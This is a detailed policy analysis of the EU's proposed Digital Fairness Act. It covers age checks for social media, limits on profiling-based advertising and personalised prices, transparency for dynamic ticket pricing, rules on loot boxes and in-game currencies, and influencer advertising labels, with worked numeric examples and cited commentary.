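Civil-liberties groups object mainly to the effect on adults. Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the KIDS Act would put online services behind age gates and undermine the privacy of all users. He is right that a platform can't identify its 14-year-olds without checking many people of other ages. How much privacy they lose depends on the method, and the loss could be very small with single-use tokens and zero-knowledge proofs. But better cryptography would not help people without a suitable phone or identity document, who may be the ones who most depend on an online community.

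The technology industry makes the same argument. The title of one statement, *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns* (Peters, 2026), sums up its position. This concern for privacy invites some scepticism because it comes from companies whose business depends on personal data, but it could still be right. Platforms disagree about who should do the checking. Meta has campaigned for app stores to verify ages, which would move the cost and the legal risk to Apple and Google.

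Child-safety advocates mostly want age assurance, but not all want it used to keep children off online services. The British charity 5Rights argued in *But How Do They Know It Is a Child?* (2021) that services can treat children appropriately only if they know which users are children, and that the checks must not compromise children's privacy. In 2024 more than 140 Australian experts and organisations, many of them concerned with children's rights, signed an open letter calling their government's planned social media ban too blunt an instrument.

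The EU's expert panel on child safety online weighed the advantages and drawbacks of age restrictions in a 150-page report with 14 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *European Commission calls for mandated age assurance for social media*. The European Commission notes in the proposal that the panel's co-chairs called the DFA a key opportunity to make children's protection central to consumer law. The "reasonable certainty" threshold will probably disappoint them.

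#### National governments and the French ruling

Several member states began work on their own age limits for social media before the Commission acted. By May 2026, Spain was planning a minimum age of 16, Denmark and Slovenia were drafting rules to set it at 15, and Austria was drafting rules to set it at 14, according to The Next Web (2026). Parliament had called for 16 in November 2025, with access from 13 if parents agree. The KIDS Act's single age of 15 is meant to replace these differing national limits, although von der Leyen had left room in July for stricter ones (The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*).

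The Commission had already made separate national bans on social media difficult. EU law requires governments to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for online services. Under two Court of Justice judgments, from 1996 and 2000, courts can refuse to apply rules that a government failed to notify properly. Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's approach to age verification* describes how the Commission has used this procedure against such bans.

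France went furthest and passed a ban for under-15s, but its Constitutional Council struck the law down. Inside Privacy reports that the Council found the ban restricted freedom of expression more than its purpose justified, and that the legislature had not provided the privacy safeguards required for the age checks the ban would need.

The ruling doesn't bind the EU, but the Court of Justice would apply a similar proportionality test if someone challenged the KIDS Act. The case for the draft is good on privacy, because it sets conditions for age checks and the Commission can offer a reasonably private tool. The case is weaker on freedom of expression. The draft is milder than a complete ban, since it allows supervised accounts from 13 and doesn't restrict what people can already watch without an account. But a 14-year-old whose parents refuse still couldn't post anything on any large platform,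 and a court would want good evidence that this protects her.

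## What would change for personalised advertising and prices?

The DFA's rules on personalised advertising and prices concern profiling, which EU data-protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to assess things about a person, such as their health, interests or finances. For example, a sports shop might use software to infer from a customer's searches that she is training for a marathon. The shop could use that profile to show her advertisements for running watches, which Article 12 would limit, or to charge her more for a watch, which Article 13 would limit.

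Personalised pricing means that different people see different prices for the same thing at the same time. Under dynamic pricing, the price changes for everyone as demand changes. Suppose a hotel charges everyone €100 for a room in the morning and €130 in the evening, when few rooms are left. The €30 rise is dynamic pricing. If the hotel then offers Marek the room for €115 because his browsing suggests that he is comparing hotels, while Lucía still sees €130, the €15 difference is personalised pricing.

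### Which advertisements would Article 12 ban?

Article 12 would prohibit traders from using profiling to target advertisements at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. It would also prohibit targeting people of any age based on the GDPR's "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The DSA already imposes both bans on online platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 would in substance extend them to other traders, while platforms would remain under the DSA.

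An online pharmacy that sells only its own stock is not a platform, so the DSA's bans don't apply to it. The Court of Justice held in October 2024 that customers' orders for medicines are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription. Under the GDPR, the pharmacy can still use an order for sleeping pills for advertising if the customer explicitly consents. The DSA's ban has no exception for consent, and Article 12 follows it closely, so the pharmacy would probably have to stop using orders for sleeping pills to target mattress adverts. It could still advertise mattresses on its page about insomnia, because that doesn't require a profile.

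The Next Web says the ban covers sensitive data used "in harmful ways", but the blog's account of Article 12 doesn't include that condition. If it did apply, an authority would have to show what harm a mattress advertisement does, which would be difficult.

### What did the Commission leave out?

BEUC complains that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". An eating disorder is a health condition, so Article 12 would stop traders from using that label to target advertisements. Old age is not a special category of data, so traders could probably still use "fragile senior" unless it refers to a medical condition. The impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which would have covered both labels, but Article 12 omits it.

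An authority could still act against a company that used the "fragile senior" label to frighten people into buying overpriced burglar alarms, but the authority would have to rely on the general rules against misleading and aggressive practices. That makes such cases slower and less certain.

The Commission had a reason to be careful, because a ban on using information about people's money problems would stop companies from targeting them with free debt advice as well as expensive loans. The legislature could instead prohibit using the information to exploit people, which is roughly what the preferred option did.

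Some critics want to go much further. On the day of the proposal, Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, called the act patchwork that leaves people unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, thinks the act is too soft on personalised advertising. BEUC had asked the Commission to consider a general ban on advertising based on tracking or profiling.

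The critics are right that Article 12 restricts one use of profiles and does not limit data collection. A general ban would be much easier to enforce, since an authority would not have to find out which data a company used. But it would also cost newspapers and free apps some of their revenue, and affect advertisements that few people mind, such as the one for running watches. A ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would harm ordinary advertising less, so it is the more obvious amendment for Parliament to make.

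### When would a personalised price be illegal?

Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop could still charge a healthy 40-year-old more because he owns an expensive phone. Since 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to tell consumers when software has personalised a price, but not how much more they are paying or why. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* notes that EU equality law also restricts the use of characteristics such as race and sex in pricing.

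The dating app Tinder offered younger users lower prices for its premium services without telling people. In March 2024, after an investigation by national authorities, it promised to inform users about personalised discounts. Article 13 would change little here. Tinder could still charge by age as long as it said so, because a 45-year-old who pays more than a 25-year-old is not a minor and is not normally vulnerable.

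People will argue over what counts as "harm". If a game charges a 15-year-old €12 for something that others get for €10, the extra €2 may or may not count. If it doesn't, Article 13 would prohibit very little. A low price can also be harmful, such as when a betting site offers cheap credits to someone it knows is trying to give up gambling. The text should state that a higher price is itself harm, without excluding harmful low prices like the betting site's.

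The knowledge requirement creates a different problem. Pricing software might learn that people who search for a flight home at three in the morning will pay more, without anyone at the airline knowing that many of them have just had a death in the family. The airline would profit from their grief, could truthfully say that it did not know about it, and would not have to process extra data to find out. Domínguez de Olazábal's objection that companies infer weaknesses from behaviour applies especially to software that can exploit a weakness without identifying it.

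BEUC wanted a simpler rule, under which companies could use tracking and profiling only to reduce prices. This would avoid arguments about harm and knowledge, but companies could get round it by raising the standard price. If a shop raised the price of a €10 shirt to €15 and sent a €5 voucher to everyone except those likely to pay in full, every personalised price would still count as a reduction. The rule would also need to limit the standard price.

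Retailers find even the narrower ban unworkable. In a statement published by APA-OTS, Elisa Rudolph of bevh also objects that undefined legal terms create new uncertainty. Her worry about vulnerable people in advertising audiences fits Article 12 poorly, since vulnerability is not one of its tests, but her complaint about undefined terms is a fair criticism of "harm" in Article 13. Still, the knowledge requirement should protect most honest shops, because Article 13 would not affect a shop that charges everyone the same or changes prices only with demand.

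### How common are personalised prices?

The best-known European evidence on personalised pricing is old and shows little of it. For a market study published in 2018, the European Commission had researchers pose as shoppers on 160 websites in eight member states. They compared the prices shown when a site could observe a shopper's characteristics with those shown when it could not. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of cases, and the median difference was below 1.6%. Personalised ranking was much more common, with 61% of the sites changing the order or selection of offers.

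Ranking can cost people money too. If a travel site puts €180 hotels at the top for one visitor and €110 hotels for another, the first visitor will probably spend more, even though both see the same price for each hotel. Article 13 covers prices, so an authority would have to challenge the ranking under other rules.

Pricing software has improved greatly since 2018, and test shoppers struggle to imitate a customer whose purchases a shop has recorded for years. Outsiders also struggle to tell why two prices differ. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and other American groups had more than 400 volunteers check grocery prices on Instacart, a delivery service. About three quarters of the products had more than one price at the same time, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random tests, not personal data, and it soon ended the tests. If that is right, Article 13 would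 not have applied, but an authority would need the company's records to check the explanation.

Personalised prices can benefit many customers while hurting customers as a group. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at the American recruitment site ZipRecruiter to build and test personalised prices. They estimated that personalisation raised profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers were better off, because the company offered lower prices to those who would not otherwise have bought, but the rest lost more in total than these customers gained.

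ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses looking for staff, so the figures may not apply to consumers. The result still weakens the case for a total ban on personalised pricing, which could take discounts away from people who can't afford the standard price. It also supports special protection for vulnerable people, who may pay more because they are desperate or have no time to compare prices.

### How would a ticket sale work?

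In August 2024 thousands of Oasis fans queued online for hours and found at checkout that prices had jumped. According to The Star's *EU lawmakers push for new 'dynamic pricing' rules after Oasis fans complain* (2024), eight of Ireland's 14 members of the European Parliament then backed calls to change the DSA. The Commission has addressed the issue in the DFA instead. Companies that run virtual queues for cultural and sports events with dynamic pricing would have to show the current price in real time and the highest possible price.

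Suppose 20,000 standing tickets go on sale at €80, and the price rises by €20 after every 2,500 tickets, up to €220. Aoife is willing to pay €120. She joins the queue behind 6,000 people, who each buy two tickets, and the site serves 1,500 people an hour.

| Aoife's time in the queue | Tickets sold | Current price | Highest possible price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours | 0 | €80 | €220 |
| 1 hour | 3,000 | €100 | €220 |
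| 2 hours | 6,000 | €120 | €220 |
| 3 hours | 9,000 | €140 | €220 |
| 4 hours | 12,000 | €160 | €220 |

Without the display, Aoife might wait four hours and then have a few minutes to decide whether to pay €160. With it, she could leave after two and a half hours, when the price passes her limit. If many people ahead of her also left, tickets would sell more slowly and those who stayed would pay less. An estimate of the price at her place in the queue would help her more, because she could decide at the start whether to wait.

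The seller could weaken the rule by announcing an absurdly high maximum, such as €2,000, so the maximum is useful only if the seller has to base it on a realistic plan. Aoife would also want to know that the price can't rise to €180 while she types in her card number. Euroconsumers calls for a ban on price changes during a purchase in *Dynamic Pricing in Digital Consumer Markets* (2026), but the Commission's highlights, reproduced by EUbusiness, don't mention one.

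#### Tiered prices

The seller could also divide the tickets into eight batches in advance and give each batch a fixed price. Aoife would still pay €160, but the seller could call this "tiered" pricing and argue that the rule doesn't apply. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that Ticketmaster UK seemed to regard tiers as less problematic, although tiers also make people pay more because of their place in the queue.

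The Oasis sale would test the DFA's definition of dynamic pricing. The British competition authority found no evidence that software had adjusted the prices for the UK concerts in real time. Ticketmaster had sold cheaper standing tickets first and then released others at a much higher price. In September 2025 it agreed to make its pricing clearer, but the authority did not force it to give refunds (Downes, *Oasis tickets*). If the DFA's definition excluded tiered prices, the queue rule would not cover a sale much like the one that prompted it. The Dublin sale is before the Irish courts, so existing law may already cover part of the problem (Finnerty, 2026, *Doherty welcomes Ticketmaster going before courts over Oasis tickets scandal*).

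#### Should the EU ban dynamic ticket prices?

Consumer groups and parts of the live-music sector wanted a ban on dynamic pricing. Live DMA's *Joint Call to Ban Dynamic Pricing in Live Events* (2025) argues that the practice favours those most willing to pay. Euroconsumers (2026) argues that transparency can backfire, because a notice about dynamic pricing pressures fans to buy at once. It cites British research on football tickets that found prices effectively never fall.

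That pressure is real for someone at the checkout, but it is less of a problem for someone with 6,000 people ahead of them, who can't buy yet and can use the information to leave. The display is therefore worth having, although it doesn't help a fan who can't afford the ticket.

Who gains from dynamic pricing depends on what the seller would otherwise have charged. If all 20,000 tickets sell, the average price in Aoife's sale is €150. Compared with a flat price of €150, half the buyers pay less and half pay more. Compared with a flat price of €80, nobody pays less and 17,500 buyers pay more. Consumer Scotland's *Dynamic pricing* (2024) says that dynamic pricing helps sellers take more of what people are willing to pay, but can also let some people buy at a lower price.

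Air travel offers better evidence of such gains. In *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (2022), Kevin Williams found that flexible fares lower prices for early, price-sensitive travellers and keep seats free for late bookers who will pay more. The case for dynamic pricing is weaker for concerts, because a popular one may sell out in a morning and being early is mostly luck. The Commission's decision to single out events therefore makes sense.

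The ticket industry replies that higher official prices leave less profit for touts. Euroconsumers' *Can the Digital Fairness Act finally end ticket resale turmoil* answers that this only changes which site makes the money. Both have a point. If Aoife's concert had a flat price of €80 and some fans would pay €200, touts could make up to €120 a ticket. A ban on dynamic pricing would therefore work best alongside a limit on resale prices, such as the Irish law against selling tickets for many large events above face value.

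### What about hidden fees and false discounts?

The Commission names hidden fees as a problem, but its highlights include no specific rule against them and don't mention false discounts or price comparisons. The proposal's explanatory memorandum lists "unfair marketing practices related to prices" among the subjects of the new rules, so the act may go beyond ticket queues. Existing law already covers many of these practices.

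If Aoife's €160 ticket came with a compulsory €18 booking fee shown only on the last page, the seller would have met its duty under the Consumer Rights Directive to state the total before she ordered. It might still have broken the UCPD, which requires an offer to include unavoidable charges in the price. The DFA would carry that rule over. The price in the queue should include the fee so that Aoife can compare the full amount with her €120 limit.

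In an experiment on the American ticket site StubHub, users who saw fees only at checkout spent about 21% more than those who saw them from the start, according to *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021) by Tom Blake and colleagues. Experienced users were affected too, so people don't simply learn to expect the fees.

When a shop advertises a discount, the EU's Price Indication Directive generally requires it to state the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. A shop that sells a coat for €100, raises it to €140 for a weekend and then advertises €100 as "29% off" breaks this rule. In 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that shops must calculate the percentage from the 30-day low.

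The 30-day rule doesn't apply when a shop compares its price with the manufacturer's recommended price. A shop can advertise a €60 kettle as "€40 below the recommended price" even if almost nobody sells it for €100. An authority can challenge this as misleading, but must show that the comparison is likely to influence buyers. A rule requiring the recommended price to be one that shops actually charge would make these cases much easier.

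## What would change for video games?

Many popular video games are free to download and make their money from purchases during play. A minority of players pay for everyone else. The European Games Developer Federation's statement *Commission’s Consumer Protection Plans Threaten the Games Industry* cites EU figures from 2025 showing that only 35% of players had spent money on games in the previous six months.

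Suppose a free game lets players build castles and attack each other's. The company sells coins, a virtual currency, for euros, and players spend the coins on everything else. For 1,000 coins, a player can open a loot box, a chest with a random item inside, usually a common banner and very occasionally a dragon. Paying 300 coins to finish a wall now instead of in two days is "pay-to-progress". Buying a catapult stronger than any that non-paying players can get is "pay-to-win". Buying a purple roof that changes only how the castle looks is neither.

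### The rules for adults and for minors

Three articles of the DFA deal with these sales. Article 14 covers virtual currencies, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog confirms from the published text. The numbers of the other two come from the leaked draft, as quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026). Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) reports that the published proposal "largely matches" that draft.

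| What the game sells | Rule for all players | Extra rule for minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items priced in virtual currency (Article 14) | The game must show each item's value in real money | Paid currency stays off until a parent or guardian approves it |
| Loot boxes (Article 15) | The game must disclose the possible items and the odds, and let players switch loot boxes off | No sales to minors |
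| Pay-to-win and pay-to-progress (Article 16) | None | No sales to minors |

The DFA's term for loot boxes is "paid-for variable reward systems". Petrov (2026) explains in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that the term also covers prize wheels and card packs, such as the Ultimate Team packs in the football game *EA Sports FC*. The rules for minors would apply if a game is directed at minors, or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. Games would also need the separate off switch for streaks and unprompted notifications.

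Players can't easily tell from the odds how much they are likely to spend. Suppose a chest costs €9.99 and has a 2% chance of containing a dragon. A player would need to open 50 chests on average, at a cost of about €500, but more than a third of players who open 50 would still have no dragon. Players would learn more from a notice giving the average cost of a dragon than from one giving the 2% chance.

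Companies could also obscure the odds by grouping items. According to Mobilegamer.biz, the leaked draft required companies to disclose the odds of getting each item, but Petrov, writing after publication, describes odds for each type of item. If disclosing odds by type is enough, the castle game could announce a 2% chance of a "legendary creature" even if there are 40 such creatures and the chance of getting the dragon is 0.05%.

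A legal duty to disclose loot-box odds would still improve on the current situation. Apple has required games in its store to disclose them since 2017. In *What Are the Odds?*, Leon Xiao, Laura Henderson and Philip Newall checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK in 2021. Of those with loot boxes, only 64% disclosed the odds. In China, where the law requires disclosure, the figure was 96%.

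### What does a 1,000-coin chest cost?

Consumer advocates complain that virtual currencies such as coins and gems obscure what an item costs, according to a summary by the law firm Heuking (2026). The firm mentions games that have several layers of currency and sell it in packs that don't match the price of any item.

Article 14 would require companies to show the price of in-game items in the currency the player used to buy the in-game coins. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this price can be an estimate. Petrov reports that if an item has no direct value in money, the company would have to calculate one from the full amount the player paid for the coins, leaving out bulk bonuses and promotions. Loyalty points would be exempt.

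Suppose the castle game sells 5,000 coins plus 500 bonus coins for €49.95.

- Without the bonus, each coin costs €49.95 ÷ 5,000, or just under one cent. The chest would show a price of €9.99.
- With the bonus, each coin costs €49.95 ÷ 5,500, and the chest would show €9.08.

The DFA's method gives a price of €9.99. A player who buys the 5,500-coin pack for €49.95 and opens five chests has 500 coins left, which is not enough for a sixth. Unless the player spends those coins on something else, each chest has cost €9.99. A company could object that this overstates the price, because someone who spends all 5,500 coins pays €9.08 per thousand.

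The company might drop the word "bonus" and sell "5,500 coins" for €49.95 next to a pack of 1,000 for €9.99, which is the same discount. The sensible reading is that this is also a bulk bonus, so the chest would still show €9.99. The text should make this explicit, since otherwise companies could avoid the rule by relabelling the pack.

The displayed price can also be lower than what a player must spend. If a drawbridge costs 1,200 coins and the smallest pack holds 1,000 coins for €9.99, the game would show €11.99, but a player with no coins would have to buy two packs for €19.98. The player would then have 800 coins left over, which gives them a reason to come back and buy more.

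#### The earlier action by consumer authorities

National consumer authorities have been pushing for much of this under existing law. In March 2025 their joint body, the CPC Network, published principles on in-game currency alongside a case against Star Stable, a Swedish company whose horse-riding game is popular with children. Under the principles, companies should show prices in real money and should not force players to buy more currency than they need.

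On 30 September 2026, six weeks before the DFA proposal, the network followed up with action against nine companies. The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026) lists *Candy Crush Saga*, *Minecraft*, *Clash of Clans* and *Valorant* among the games involved. The companies include Activision Blizzard King, Riot, Supercell and Ubisoft, according to Wagner's *European Consumer Protection Agencies Take Action Game Companies With Ingame Purchases* (2026).

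The industry rejects the legal basis. The *Joint statement from European Games Developer Federation and Video Games Europe* (2025) accused the network of inventing "new legal theories". After the September action, the two trade bodies repeated their disagreement over how to classify in-game currencies (Steininger, 2026, *VGE and EGDF Speak of Substantial Disagreement With CPC*). The dispute is roughly about when the sale happens. If a player buys only the coins, the company has met its duties once it states the price of the pack, but if opening a chest is also a purchase, the chest needs its own price.

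Article 14 would end the argument about prices, because the duty to show them would no longer depend on that classification. It might not settle whether a player can withdraw from a purchase made with coins. BEUC wants the law to state expressly that players can do so within the usual 14 days.

### Is a game rated 16 aimed at children?

PEGI, the age-rating system for games in most of Europe, labels each game with the youngest age for which it is suitable (3, 7, 12, 16 or 18). Petrov reports that under the DFA, a rating could serve as evidence of whom a game targets, alongside account data and marketing. According to the recitals of the leaked draft, a game could count as aimed at minors if it was rated suitable for people under 18, and minors would count as a significant part of the audience if they made up at least 25% of it.

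Video Games Europe and EGDF conclude that in practice every game rated below 18 would count as directed at children. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this the "PEGI 18 trap". A studio would have to remove ordinary commercial features for everyone, or lock teenagers out of a game that is suitable for them.

A recent change at PEGI tightens the trap. Since June 2026, PEGI has given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16, which is why *EA Sports FC* moved up from 3. Petrov points out the circle this creates. Selling card packs earns the game a 16, a 16 puts it among the games directed at minors, and games directed at minors may not sell card packs. On that reading, the publisher would have three ways out:

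| Choice | Likely rating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the card packs and the present rating | 16 | The packs fall under the ban |
| Remove the card packs | Possibly 3 again | Children can play, and the publisher loses the revenue from packs |
| Keep the packs and seek a higher rating | 18 | Adults can buy packs, but a football game becomes unsuitable for 17-year-olds |

Even with an 18, the publisher could not sell packs to a player it knew to be under age.

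PEGI and the Commission have drawn the line for paid random items at different ages. PEGI uses a label of 16 to tell parents that a 16-year-old may play, but a 16-year-old is still a minor. Either body could change its age limit.

The industry has a stronger complaint about the rest of the catalogue. A railway-timetable simulator might have an age rating of 3 but hardly any players under 40. Its publisher can use account data to rebut the rating, and should win, if the rating is only evidence of whom the game is for, but has no answer if authorities treat the rating as decisive. Parliament and the Council could fix this by adding one sentence saying that a rating alone never shows whom a game is for.

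Relying on the 25% figure instead would miss some games that many minors play. A game with ten million European players, a fifth of them minors, would fall below the threshold despite having two million minors. The company would then have to apply the stricter rules to those players only where it knew their ages.

### Mixed ages, old coins and artificial difficulty

Most big games have players of all ages, and the text does not explain how these games should treat purchases that players need in order to progress. Petrov credits the trade magazine Game Developer with pointing out this gap.

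The company behind the castle game could block the catapult for minors and keep selling it to adults. This would protect a 14-year-old's money but make the game less fair to her, because she would face opponents with a weapon she can't buy. The company could match minors only against each other, or let everyone earn the catapult by playing. But it would first need to know whether it can lawfully sell the catapult even to adults in a game "directed at minors".

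The second gap, which Petrov takes from GamesIndustry.biz, concerns coins that players already own. Suppose a 13-year-old boy bought 3,000 coins before the rules applied. If switching the currency off only prevents new purchases, he can still spend them, but if it also blocks spending, he has lost about €30 unless a parent approves. It would be fairer to let him spend the coins on fixed-price items or to refund him.

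It is also unclear what pay-to-win and pay-to-progress cover. The Scottish Games Network reports that the trade bodies fear almost any standard purchase or boost could qualify. The draft refers to paid ways past artificial difficulty, but developers design all the difficulty in a game, so the word "artificial" does little to limit which purchases are covered. Someone who pays €15 for a new story chapter is also paying to progress, and it would be odd to forbid that.

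A better test is whether the company put the obstacle there to sell players a way past it. If players win 40% of their attempts at level 29 but only 3% at level 30, where the game first offers a €2 booster, the company should have to explain the drop. An authority would need the company's records to find these win rates.

### Do loot boxes cause gambling problems?

People who buy more loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 players for *Video Game Loot Boxes Are Linked to Problem Gambling* (2018) and found that the severity of players' gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in their loot box spending. When Zendle and colleagues surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 for *Adolescents and Loot Boxes* (2019), the figure was about 12%. A meta-analysis by Shaun Garea and colleagues (2021) put the average correlation at 0.26, on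 a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is a small to moderate link, and other researchers have found it repeatedly.

The cause of the link between loot boxes and problem gambling is in dispute. Loot boxes might teach people to gamble, people who already gamble too much might be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people might be prone to both. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

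Two studies provide slightly stronger evidence. In *The Gamblers of the Future?* (2023), Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark followed several hundred young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the end. This is consistent with loot boxes leading people into gambling, although impulsive people might have started anyway. Zendle also surveyed players of *Heroes of the Storm* before and after its publisher removed loot boxes in 2019. Players with gambling problems spent less in the game afterwards, while other players did not. This suggests that the loot boxes themselves had led them to spend more, but the survey had only 112 participants.

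For adults, it matters less whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, because companies profit from those problems either way. James Close and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 5% of buyers produce half of all loot-box revenue, and that nearly a third of those heavy spenders are problem gamblers. Most children don't have a gambling problem yet, so the case for a ban depends more on whether loot boxes lead to one, or on the simpler view that a child shouldn't be paying €9.99 for a 2% chance at any prize.

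The evidence is arguably strongest for the group to which the Digital Fairness Act gives only the option to turn loot boxes off. That option would help those people more if they had to wait a day to turn loot boxes back on. British gambling sites already make customers wait 24 hours before a higher deposit limit takes effect.

### What happened when Belgium banned them?

In April 2018 the Belgian gambling regulator concluded that paid loot boxes broke the country's gambling law and threatened companies with criminal prosecution. Some large publishers complied, including Electronic Arts, which stopped selling its football game's currency in Belgium in January 2019.

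Four years after the regulator's decision, Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium for *Breaking Ban* (2023) and found that 82 still made money from paid random rewards. The share was about the same among games rated suitable for ages 12 and up. In the UK, which had no ban, he and his colleagues had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100. Xiao concluded that the regulator had not effectively enforced the ban, and that the ban gave parents a false sense of security.

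Belgium's experience shows that a ban achieves very little without enforcement, but an enforced ban might still work. Belgium's gambling regulator had to monitor thousands of foreign apps, and companies could dispute whether a loot box was gambling. Electronic Arts won such a dispute in the Netherlands in 2022, when the country's highest administrative court cancelled a €10 million penalty over its card packs. Article 15 would avoid this dispute, because an authority would only have to show that the company sold a paid random reward to a minor.

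### The industry's objections

Video Games Europe and EGDF called the proposal "game over for the European games industry" on the day it appeared. In a statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), they argued that the rules would leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as PEGI ratings, parental controls and spending tools. Todd Green, the president of King, warned of "dramatic consequences" for Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios. Ilkka Paananen, the head of Supercell, had predicted a "critical blow" in 2025, during the earlier dispute over the authorities' principles on in-game currency.

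The claim that existing protections work is doubtful. In another 2023 study, *Beneath the Label*, Xiao found that 71% of popular games with loot boxes on Google's app store lacked the warning label that the industry's own rules required. Parental controls work better, but only for children whose parents set them up. Article 14 uses much the same tool and reverses the default, so it seems unlikely to undermine parental controls.

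In June, the German trade association game (2026) asked for rules that build on the age-rating systems instead of blanket bans. According to Petrov, it now objects that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. This is a fair point about pay-to-progress. A 17-year-old with a weekend job can buy a concert ticket, so it is strange that she couldn't pay €3 to finish building a wall in a game. The objection is less persuasive for loot boxes, because gambling laws usually set the minimum age at 18 or higher.

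Changes made for Europe could also reach players elsewhere, because publishers may not want to maintain separate versions of their games. But the Belgian experience suggests that they can maintain separate versions if enough money is at stake.

BEUC welcomed the proposal, although it had asked for much more in March 2026, when it called for a ban on premium currencies, paid loot boxes and pay-to-win for players of all ages. The Commission's version is closer to what the Spanish government requested in a paper of 2 June, which concentrated on safeguards for minors, according to Agence Europe's *Spain wants “clear safeguards” for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*.

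### Stop Killing Games

Some players want the act to cover server shutdowns as well, which often leave people unable to play online games they paid for. The Stop Killing Games campaign, which wants publishers to leave such games playable, collected more than a million signatures for a petition. In June 2026, the Commission declined to propose a binding rule. According to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026), the campaign now plans to ask members of Parliament to add rules on the end of a game's life to the DFA.

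A law about selling could easily include a duty to tell buyers how long a game's servers will run. This would help someone about to spend €49.95 on coins in May for a game that the company plans to close in June. A duty to keep games playable would fit awkwardly in such a law, because it concerns how companies design and maintain a product.

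## What would influencers and the brands that pay them have to do?

Influencers earn money by promoting products to their online followers. These promotions often look like a friend's recommendation, so followers may not realise that a company paid for them. EU law already prohibits hidden advertising. But according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2025), the rules are spread across consumer, platform and media law, and the duties of the influencer, the brand and any agency between them are not always clear. Article 11 of the DFA would bring the main duties together.

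### Who would count as an influencer?

The definition in Article 3(15), as quoted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, covers traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products "in exchange for payment". Suppose Nora posts cooking videos to 200,000 followers. In March a manufacturer pays her €2,000 to praise its rice cooker, and the definition clearly covers that. In April another company sends her a €150 blender without asking for anything, and she recommends it. In May she starts selling her own chilli oil.

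The blender is a harder case. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that "payment" for a promotion in a magazine can be anything with a monetary value, but that it must have a definite link to the promotion. If courts read Article 3(15) the same way, a free blender could be payment, but the company could argue that there was no link because Nora promised nothing. The European Commission's *Influencer Legal Hub* tells creators to disclose content they make "in exchange for products or services", which also leaves it unclear whether a gift counts when the creator promised nothing.

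British guidance for creators, *Social media endorsements*, expressly covers gifts from businesses that ask for nothing in return. A report on the website of Sveriges Konsumenter, a Swedish consumer organisation, also uses a wide definition that includes "direct or indirect benefits". This wide approach is better because a company that sends 500 free blenders to influencers is plainly hoping for videos about them. German law makes such cases easier to prove by presuming that the influencer received something for a promotion unless they can show otherwise.

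Nobody pays Nora to promote her own chilli oil, so a literal reading of Article 3(15) leaves out her videos about it. If she set up a company that paid her a fee for each video, the definition might apply, although viewers would see the same thing. This gap matters little if the bottle has her name on it, but followers may not know she owns a brand with a different name. An authority could still use the general rule against hiding commercial intent, though it would have to show a likely effect on buyers. The British guidance covers posts about a creator's own business.

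The quoted definition doesn't mention computer-generated influencers. The company that runs an avatar can be a trader, although the avatar itself can't. The wording leaves open whether that company uses "their popularity" when followers like the character but have never heard of the company.

Some creators object that the definition treats them only as sellers. Voxeurop's opinion piece *Influencers or journalists?* complains that the act gives people who report the news on YouTube or TikTok "liability and no voice". But their viewers need to know when they are paid to recommend a mattress, just as Nora's viewers do, and Article 11 would not regulate the reporting around the advertisement. Whether online journalists should have the rights and duties of the press is a question for media law. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, at the European University Institute, sees risks both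 in extending regulation to influencers without clear criteria and in leaving them unaccountable.

### The label and the platform's own tool

Nora would have to label each communication "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". If she promoted the rice cooker in one long video and five short clips, all six would need a label. She could not hide the label among hashtags or at the end of a post, or present the promotion as a personal experience, according to Ticinonews' *Stretta UE sugli influencer, stop alla pubblicità nascosta* (2026).

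On platforms covered by the DSA, Nora would also have to use the platform's declaration tool. The DSA already requires platforms to offer one and to show other users that a declared post is commercial. The largest platforms must include declared posts in their public advertising archives, so an authority could look up her promotions without watching all her videos.

The platform's label might not contain either of the required terms. Instagram, for example, has long used "paid partnership". Unless platforms change their wording, creators may need two labels on the same post.

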